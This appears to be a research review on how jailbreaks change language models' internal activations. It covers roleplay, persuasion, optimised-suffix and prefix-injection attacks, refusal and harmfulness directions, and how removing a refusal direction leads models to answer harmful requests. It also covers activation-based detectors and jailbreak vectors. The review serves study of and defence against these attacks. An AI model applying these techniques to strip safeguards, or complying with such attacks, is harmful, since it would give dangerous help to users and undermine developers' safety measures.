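# Jailbreaks in the representation space of language models

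## Jailbreaks, activations and directions

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a language model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with crime, harassment, disinformation and similar harms, but people have been finding ways around that training since ChatGPT's first release in 2022. Most research on jailbreaks involves trying prompts and counting how many the model answers. A smaller body of work examines the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, to identify what a successful jailbreak changes. This work relies on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Some of these studies test whether a tool normally used to steer a model's persona, meaning its character traits or the role it plays, can also expose jailbreaks or defend against them.

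*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an early formal definition of a jailbreak. The attacker wants an on-topic answer to a prompt P that the model refuses, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attacker can only type into a chat window, and cannot see the model's parameters or alter its earlier messages.

### The main types of jailbreak

In persona and roleplay framing, the attacker tells the model to be a certain character or act out a scene, but states the harmful request openly. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, call the text around the request a wrapper and split it into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Persuasive rewriting instead changes the wording of the request, for instance by giving it a respectable purpose. In automated versions such as PAIR, a second model rewrites the request and revises it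 after each failed attempt.

An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, often unreadable to a person, that a search algorithm appends to the request and adjusts until the model starts to agree. The best-known method is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). Code disguise rewrites the request as a programming task. With a prefilled answer, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Chat windows don't normally allow this, so the nearest equivalent for an ordinary user is prefix injection (Wei and colleagues' term), where the prompt tells the model to begin with a phrase of agreement.

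### Two explanations from behaviour

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that a model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other two goals. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, so the model can understand and act on some inputs that it has never learned to refuse.

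They tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing. Prefix injection got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% of the requests. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, the rate fell to 6%, which suggests that the content of the opening matters, not just the instruction to use one. (With 32 requests that is seven answers against two, so the size of the gap is uncertain.) Requests written in a text encoding illustrated mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 was capable enough to read them, but its safety training did not cover them, and it gave harmful answers to 34%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it could not read the requests, and 91% of its outcomes were neither refusals nor answers.

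Those models are long out of date, but the two explanations are still in use. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis, but says nobody sufficiently understands why safeguards fail under particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases its experiments on mismatched generalisation.

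A model's behaviour alone often fits both explanations. A roleplay prompt may work because the objective of following instructions outweighs safety, or because safety training contained few similar prompts. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and left open whether anyone could find the mechanism. Activations offer a rough way to separate the two explanations. If objectives compete, the model should recognise that a request is harmful and answer anyway, whereas if safety training failed to generalise, it should not recognise the harm at all. This test is imperfect because training might also fail to generalise at the step between recognising harm and refusing.

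### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the token at position *i* enters layer *l* as $x_i^{(l)}$, and the layer makes two additions to it:

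$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention term adds information only from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP term (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. Because every layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers describe a residual stream that all layers read from and write to. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

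A chat template wraps the user's request in special tokens. Some of these come between the request and the answer, and mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same harmful instructions with and without these tokens. Removing them lowered the refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B. The tokens carry no content of their own, and the last token of the request can already draw on all of it, so missing information cannot explain the drop. Some of the computation behind refusal seems to take place at the template tokens.

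Two studies can take activations from the same model, layer and prompt and still measure different things because they read different tokens. Zhao and colleagues compare the last token of the request with the last token of the template. Chowdhury and colleagues average over all the request tokens, and separately over the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply. Even "end of the prompt" can refer to different tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the final prompt token in Qwen3-8B but a token four places earlier in Llama-3.1-8B. Several disagreements about what jailbreaks do to a model depend partly on which tokens are read.

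### Finding and using a direction

Much of this research assumes that a concept or behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along it means more or less of the thing in question. The standard way to find one is the difference in means. Take a set of texts $D^+$ that have the property and a contrasting set $D^-$ that do not, record the activation $h(x)$ for each at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

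$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length $\lVert r \rVert$ leaves a vector of length one that records only where $r$ points.

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands, that harmful requests averaged (4, 1) and that harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), and the unit direction is (1, 0). Now a harmful request arrives inside a jailbreak, and its activation is (1.5, 3). How far it lies along the direction is its projection:

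$$p(h) = \hat{r} \cdot h$$

The jailbreak prompt's projection is 1.5 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1.5. The average harmful request projects to 4 and the average harmless one to 1, so the jailbreak prompt looks almost harmless on this axis.

Many papers report cosine similarity instead, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

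Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for vectors at right angles. The jailbreak prompt scores about 0.45, the harmful average 0.97 and the harmless average 0.71. The jailbreak prompt is therefore slightly more "harmful" than the average harmless request when measured by projection, but clearly less so when measured by cosine similarity. The two measures disagree because the prompt has a large second coordinate, which lowers its cosine similarity. Comparisons between papers that use different measures therefore need some care.

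Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, and projection removal deletes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{r} \qquad\qquad h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

Steering with α = 2.5 moves the jailbreak prompt's activation from (1.5, 3) to (4, 3). Its projection now equals that of a typical harmful request, but the edit has not turned it back into the plain request, whose second coordinate is 1. A negative α subtracts the direction. Removing the direction takes the activation to (0, 3). Its projection of 0 is below the harmless average of 1, so removal does not simply make a prompt resemble a harmless one and can put the activation somewhere that ordinary text seldom does.

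A weakness of this method is that it picks up every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the harmful texts are also shorter, or mostly about chemistry, the direction will partly encode length or chemistry. Chowdhury and colleagues deal with this by writing a harmless version of each harmful request, with the same topic, grammar and output format. Separating harm from refusal is harder. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so comparing harmful and harmless prompts is almost the same as comparing refusing and answering. Whether the result is a refusal direction (one whose presence makes a model refuse) or a direction for harm itself became a separate research question.

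### Persona vectors use the same recipe

A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of its responses. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) describe the current form of the method in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They collect one set by instructing the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other by instructing it not to. They average the activations over the tokens of each response, then subtract the mean of the second set from the mean of the first. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer while it generates text.

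In the two-dimensional example, suppose that responses in some persona average (1, 4) and ordinary responses average (1, 1). The persona vector then points along (0, 1), and the jailbreak prompt at (1.5, 3) projects to 3 on it. The prompt has lost most of its projection on the harm axis and gained a good deal on the persona axis, which is roughly what one might expect if a roleplay jailbreak worked by changing the model's character. The same method works for both axes because the formulas don't depend on whether the contrast is between requests or between characters.

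The example is idealized in that its two directions are orthogonal, so adding one does not change the projection onto the other. In a real model, this holds only at the layer being edited. Later layers transform the sum, so adding a persona vector may well affect refusal there. Persona vectors also usually come from answer tokens, while most jailbreak measurements come from the prompt, and a direction found in one may not represent the same thing in the other.

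### Deciding what counts as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The simplest way to estimate it is to search each response for stock phrases of refusal and count a success if there are none. This can greatly overcount successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack, translating the requests into languages with little training data, had a 96.0% success rate by phrase matching. The rate was 2.7% when a language model judged the answers and also scored how specific and convincing they were. The researchers looked at the answers and found that 31 of 50 responses from one model merely translated the request back into English.

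Success also depends on the number of attempts. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. When Nguyen and colleagues put each request to Llama 2 a hundred times without a jailbreak, every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase. Half of the requests succeeded according to the model judge, and about 42% according to an informal reading by hand.

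Model judges also make mistakes, though sometimes only a few. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two human raters checked 300 responses. The judge called five responses compliant that both raters considered safe, and made no errors in the other direction. It flagged 67 responses as harmful, four of which both raters found incoherent.

Studies that edit activations should count incoherent responses separately, because a large enough edit can make a model's output incoherent. If an edit cuts refusals from 90 in 100 to 40, the 50 responses that are no longer refusals may be harmful answers or gibberish, and only harmful answers would show that the edit had worked as a jailbreak. Similarly, a supposed defence can lower attack success by making the model incoherent. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore label each response as refusal, harmful compliance or other, much as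 Wei and colleagues did with their "unclear" category, and Arditi and colleagues score refusal and harmfulness separately. Defences also need to be tested on harmless requests, since a model can stop every attack by refusing every request.

### Why random vectors are needed

Editing a model's activations along a direction may change its behaviour even if that direction has no special meaning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt. To show that a particular direction matters, an experiment therefore has to find a larger effect than that of a random vector of the same length.

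Random vectors are the minimum control. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used them along with two stricter controls: difference-in-means vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the contrasting texts, and vectors chosen to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real directions did. The real directions increased the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on unseen examples, while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero.

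Other results have been less consistent. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with vectors for simple word tasks. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, and four comparison vectors had little effect or a negative one. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.544, a random vector 0.175, and three vectors with other meanings between 0.612 and 0.665. A comparison with only the random vector would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to the task. This suggests a harder test for persona vectors, which is to compare them with the vector for an unrelated trait instead of a random vector.

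### Reading, influencing and explaining

Papers on jailbreaks and activations make claims of three different strengths, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that projections of activations onto some direction differ between jailbreak prompts and other prompts. This difference may be enough to build a detector, but it does not show that the model uses the difference, which could be a by-product of the prompt's length or style.

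A stronger claim is that the direction influences behaviour, and testing it requires editing activations and checking whether the answers change. Even these edits support only limited conclusions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) write in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that their own edits test whether a direction is relevant but do not establish that it causally mediates refusal. *How Far Can You Steer?* likewise warns that a specific effect does not make a direction the model's only mechanism for the behaviour.

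The strongest claim is that real jailbreaks work by acting on the direction. In the two-dimensional example, a jailbreak lowered the projection from about 4 to 1.5, and adding 2.5 restores it. If the model then refuses, that doesn't prove the claim, because adding enough of the direction makes models refuse harmless requests too. The addition might have overpowered the jailbreak without undoing it. Exchanging activations between two versions of the same prompt gives better evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues record activations from the prompt without a given roleplay component and insert them into the run that contains it, then do the reverse. If the first exchange restores refusal and the second removes it, the activations at that point carry at least part of the jailbreak's effect, at the strength the jailbreak itself produced.

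## The refusal direction and the separate harmfulness direction

Most work on jailbreaks and activations builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues. In 13 open-weight chat models, removing a single direction from the activations stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Some researchers have since found that refusal depends on more than one direction, and others dispute whether the original direction represents refusal or harm.

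### One direction that controls refusal

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues took harmful requests from four public test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For each model, they used 128 of each to compute candidate directions by difference in means, at every layer and at each template token after the request. They then tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

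The chosen vector is the one among many candidates that best turns refusal on and off, so its success shows that a model has such a direction, but not that it has only one. The researchers call the paper an existence proof.

The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals, and the models produced harmful answers. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

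Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. Its score on TruthfulQA fell from 61.8% to 59.5%, and the other models also lost accuracy on that test. Some loss is unsurprising because TruthfulQA asks about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

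The Llama 2 results fit the single-direction account less well. With the refusal direction removed and no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in another test set, HarmBench. The rate was 22.6% with the default system prompt, which includes instructions to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit disables the model's trained refusals but not its ability to follow instructions. If so, a model can still decline a request without the refusal direction.

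### How a suffix suppresses the direction

In the same paper, Arditi and colleagues tested an optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They ran each of 128 harmful requests on its own, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Each time they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt. The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random strings, so extra text alone doesn't explain why the working suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

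The researchers traced part of the suffix's effect on the refusal direction to attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They examined the eight heads that add most to the direction. Given a harmful request without the suffix, these heads drew mainly on the request. With the suffix added, they drew on the suffix instead and added much less to the direction. This analysis covers one suffix in one small model. The researchers only took measurements and did not test whether restoring the direction under the suffix would bring refusal back.

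Arditi and colleagues point out that their finding conflicts with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if harmfulness and refusal are separate directions and a suffix suppresses only the refusal direction, but nobody had yet shown this in 2024.

### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference in means. They looked for vectors that cause refusals when added, prevent them when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the vectors they found removed refusal about as well as the difference in means and lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average.

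They then looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are at right angles to one another, and the weights $\lambda_i$ can't be negative, because subtracting a refusal direction would weaken refusal. With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction between the two vectors must also control refusal. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest sampled directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in smaller models. Larger models may have more room, since an activation has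 5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

A five-dimensional cone need not mean five mechanisms, because later layers can make orthogonal directions depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in Gemma 2 2B: removing one refusal direction also weakened an orthogonal one further along. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Directions $r$ and $v$ pass if, at every layer $l$, removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged:

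$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-v},\, r\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-r},\, v\big)$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when the researchers remove $v$ throughout the model. They trained several directions to approximately meet this standard. Each still affected refusal much more than a random vector did, although the effect shrank as they added more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together produced more harmful answers than removing one, and removing enough of them produced more than removing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase, which suggests that the independent directions do different things.

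The optimisation trained every new direction on the same example refusals and answers, which the researchers had generated with the original difference-in-means direction. The paper lists this as a limitation. Another concern is that an optimiser may find directions that change a model's behaviour but that ordinary text never affects. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues trained suffixes to lower the model's activation along one of the independent directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Text can therefore affect that direction, but the test doesn't show whether existing jailbreaks do.

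### Refusals that differ by topic and by model

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crime had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular, at −0.06.

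Steering with any of the eleven directions had much the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. At the strengths reported for Gemma, every direction produced refusal rates of at least 92% on both. Rates that high leave little room for the directions to differ, but Joad and colleagues describe the same trade-off at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did vary. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, while others made it cite danger or the law.

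Removing the directions distinguished them more clearly. In three models, removing a safety-related direction nearly eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused many requests that were vague or beyond their abilities, often 30% to 50% of them. Joad and colleagues used the same method to compute directions in Qwen 7B from five random samples of prompts. Depending on the sample, removing the direction stopped the model from refusing between 16.8% and 63.8% of the requests it had previously refused. Two research groups could therefore disagree about a model's refusal direction simply because they sampled different prompts.

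Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to explain why such different directions steer alike. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Most refusal types shared a core of features, while other features were specific to a topic or style. Some of these specific features seem to work separately, since *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found in the same Gemma model that removing the features aligned with one category's direction selectively reduced refusals in that category.

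Results on newer models are mixed. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replicated the 2024 experiment and found that removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, a forum post about the Qwen3 family, reports that removing one direction was not enough in the 8B and 14B models, but removing several did reduce refusal. Directions for different topics had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. This is weak evidence that the directions are distinct, because noisy estimates of a single direction also differ. The post attributes the differences between some of the trained estimates largely to a dataset of only about 120 examples.

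The original claim holds in a weaker form. In many models, one well-chosen direction controls a large share of safety refusals. Several directions can do this, though they seem to overlap in what they act on. The chosen direction has less effect on refusals unrelated to safety, and in some newer models, removing it alone has little effect.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Refusal directions mostly come from comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts at the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues tested whether that comparison captures harm or refusal, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They read activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, and separated the two explanations by examining cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Many of the harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent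 questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill the lights in a room.

For each token, Zhao and colleagues first averaged the activations of requests that the model handled correctly. This gave one centre, $\mu_{\text{RH}}$, for refused harmful requests and another, $\mu_{\text{AH}}$, for accepted harmless ones. They then scored each mistake by which centre its activation $h$ was closer to:

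$$s(h) = \cos\big(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}\big) - \cos\big(h, \mu_{\text{AH}}\big)$$

A positive score groups a request with the harmful requests that the model refused. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests scored positive on average and refused harmless ones mostly scored negative, so the score tracked harmfulness. At the last token of the template, the signs reversed, so the score tracked whether the model refused. This reversed pattern appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2.

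The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first token and a refusal direction from the second. The cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, and adding the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models, possibly because representing a request as harmful is not always enough to trigger a refusal.

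Other work has found a similar separation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), which studies jailbreaks spread over several messages, found that directions read at the request separated prompts more reliably than directions read after it. According to *HARC* (2026), harmfulness and refusal are closely linked in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and less closely linked in the late layers.

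### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Both directions can produce refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, in which "Certainly" opens a helpful answer and "No" goes with a refusal. A direction that makes a harmless request seem harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a direction that only promotes refusal should keep it at "No".

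The results matched this prediction. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them as "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The comparison was slightly uneven because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect on the request tokens alone. A refusal vector that acts on the answer position might push the model directly towards the word "No", so its effect might not be good evidence of how the model judges the request. They also used different questions for different models, since some small models answered the original request instead of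 the question.

A later replication supports the result in one model but not in another. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a second Llama run, which matched the vector's length to that of a random vector, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The claim that this direction changes a model's judgement of harm therefore rests mainly on results from the Qwen models and on Zhao and colleagues' own runs.

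### Jailbreaks that lower refusal but not harm

Zhao and colleagues then computed both scores, averaged over layers, for three types of successful jailbreak: optimised suffixes, persuasive rewriting and ready-made wrappers. The suffixes and wrappers generally made the refusal score negative, while the harm score often stayed high. Persuasive rewriting sometimes made the harm score negative as well.

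Of Wei and colleagues' two explanations, competing objectives seems to fit the suffixes and wrappers better, while mismatched generalisation seems to fit persuasion better when it lowers the harm score. The result could also reconcile Arditi and colleagues with Zou and colleagues, because a suffix could suppress refusal at the template tokens while leaving the representation of harm in place. A similar split may occur without any jailbreak. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes unsafe answers in languages with little training data to a failure to act on harm that the activations still encode.

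These patterns may not carry over to other models, even closely related ones. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models and measured how often each one failed to refuse the same jailbreak prompts. Two copies of one pretrained model, put through the same safety training in a different order, had nearly identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. For pairs of models whose pretraining differed only in random seed, the correlation was 0.811, and the same wrapper out of 91 was the most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs. A finding about wrappers in one release of Llama may therefore be largely specific to that training run.

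### A detector built on the harm score

Zhao and colleagues used the harm score to build a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a prompt as harmful when the score is positive. It needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the two centres. It doesn't need a separate model, because it uses activations that are available before the language model starts to answer. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify prompts. Each table cell gives the percentage of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the figure for Llama Guard 3.

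| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful suffix jailbreaks | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Successful persuasion jailbreaks | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Successful wrapper jailbreaks | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful requests the model accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

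Latent Guard uses only the sign of the harm score, so these figures also indicate how often a successful jailbreak left the score positive. Suffixes almost always left it positive. Wrappers always did in the two Llama models, but in little more than half of cases in Qwen2. Persuasion lowered the score below zero in a quarter to more than half of cases, depending on the model.

The three jailbreak rows contain only harmful requests. A detector that flagged every prompt with a strange suffix or an elaborate wrapper would score 100% on them, even if it did not respond to harm. This is a particular concern for suffixes, because the last token of the request belongs to the suffix. A fairer test would include harmless requests with the same suffixes and wrappers.

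Latent Guard did worse on unfamiliar material. On hateful texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, many of which are statements rather than requests, the version built on Qwen2 caught 39.5%, compared with 74.7% for Llama Guard 3. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of harmful examples from the same category, the figure rose to 91.9%. The detector was more robust to further training of the model. When the researchers trained a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the model began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed.

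### What else the harmfulness direction might measure

A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may track whether the model is about to refuse, the topic of the prompt, or its wording. The models' mistakes help test the first possibility. At the request token, harmful requests that the models accepted did not look like harmless ones, so the direction there does not track only refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* supports this by finding that the activations of harmless requests that a model refuses overlap with those of requests that it answers.

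XSTest partly controls for wording. Its questions contain words like "kill" but fell on the harmless side at the request token, so the direction can't just be detecting alarming words. However, the pool of accepted harmless requests also included XSTest questions, so the refused ones may have landed near the centre of that pool partly because they share the set's style. Among the harmful requests, the refused ones came from two test sets and many of the accepted ones from a third, so those groups may differ in topic or severity.

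Trained detectors have failed this kind of check. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods that only count short sequences of words did about as well as probes, which are classifiers trained on activations to spot malicious prompts. Further tests, some of them on datasets cleaned of harmful meaning, showed that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words. The data usually used to compute a difference in means can have the same problem. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) contrasts 450 harmful requests from AdvBench with 450 harmless ones from a different collection, Alpaca.

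Reading the activation at a single token adds another risk, because that activation also encodes which token it is. If harmful requests in a dataset end in a full stop more often than harmless ones, a direction taken from the final token will partly measure punctuation. If matched pairs like those of Chowdhury and colleagues also ended in the same token, they would remove this problem and most of the wording problem. Zhao and colleagues did not build such pairs for their main direction.

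Topic is harder to remove, because harm seems to vary by topic. Zhao and colleagues computed harmfulness and refusal directions for each risk category in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The researchers then subtracted harmfulness directions from requests about hate and violence to test whether the model would call the requests harmless. It did so every time with the direction from the same category or the one for adult content, but 32% of the time with the one for political campaigning and 52% of the time with an average over all categories. A single harmfulness direction is therefore an average over related but distinct kinds of harm.

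Whether the two directions look separate can also depend on how they are built. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the request and the refusal direction at a later token. When both directions were taken from the request token, the similarity was 0.977, because the same prompts made up most of both contrasts. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) looked in small models for a direction that separates refusing from complying and differs from the harmfulness direction. The direction it found had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 with harmfulness, but it predicted the model's decision poorly and restored at most 7% of refusals under a strong prefilled-answer attack. Adding the harmfulness direction restored refusal, though not selectively, while a random vector of the same length restored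 none. In those models, the decision to refuse seems to be spread over many dimensions rather than lying along a second single direction.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested how refusal depends on harm by swapping activations between matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements. The swaps covered only directions that separate moral from neutral text, starting with one direction and increasing to sixteen. In OLMo 3 7B, swapping sixteen directions produced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Swapping the harmfulness direction alone produced 33% of the effect on refusal, and swapping random directions produced almost none. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on harm and on little else that the model represents about right and wrong, although with 42 pairs the gap between refusal and judgement is uncertain. In Llama 3.1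 8B, the same kind of swap produced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals appear to depend on much broader moral content.

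## Vectors taken from one jailbreak that stop others

An unreadable suffix and an instruction to play an amoral character have little in common as text, but they might change a model's activations in the same way. If so, one defence could work against both. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* by computing a vector for each type of jailbreak and using it against the other types. Their first version, posted in 2024, covered 25 jailbreak types and four models. The published version covers 26 types and seven models, and adds a test of how much the vectors depend on harmfulness.

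### Building a jailbreak vector

Ball and colleagues applied a set of jailbreaks to 352 harmful requests. Most of the jailbreaks come from Wei and colleagues' collection, and they include roleplay, rules against refusing, instructions about style, requests split into pieces and optimised suffixes. Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B were fairly easy to jailbreak. Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B resisted most types, so the researchers added a stronger jailbreak that succeeded on 78% to 95% of requests. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024.

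The jailbreak vector for type *j* at layer *l* is an average difference between two versions of the same request:

$$v_j^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[a^{(l)}(x_j) - a^{(l)}(x)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of 282 harmful requests, $x$ is the plain request, $x_j$ is the same request with the jailbreak added, and $a^{(l)}$ is the activation at the end of the instruction. Because both versions contain the same request, its topic largely cancels out, but the jailbreak's extra length and formatting do not. The average also includes requests on which the jailbreak failed, so the vector describes what a jailbreak usually does to the activations.

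### Distinct clusters, similar vectors

In the 2024 version, Ball and colleagues plotted the individual differences using principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which a set of vectors varies most. The differences clustered by jailbreak type, even for the optimised suffixes, where each request had its own suffix. In the Vicuna models, similar types were also close together, such as two that impose style rules and two that hide the request among creative writing tasks. This grouping was weaker in Qwen and MPT.

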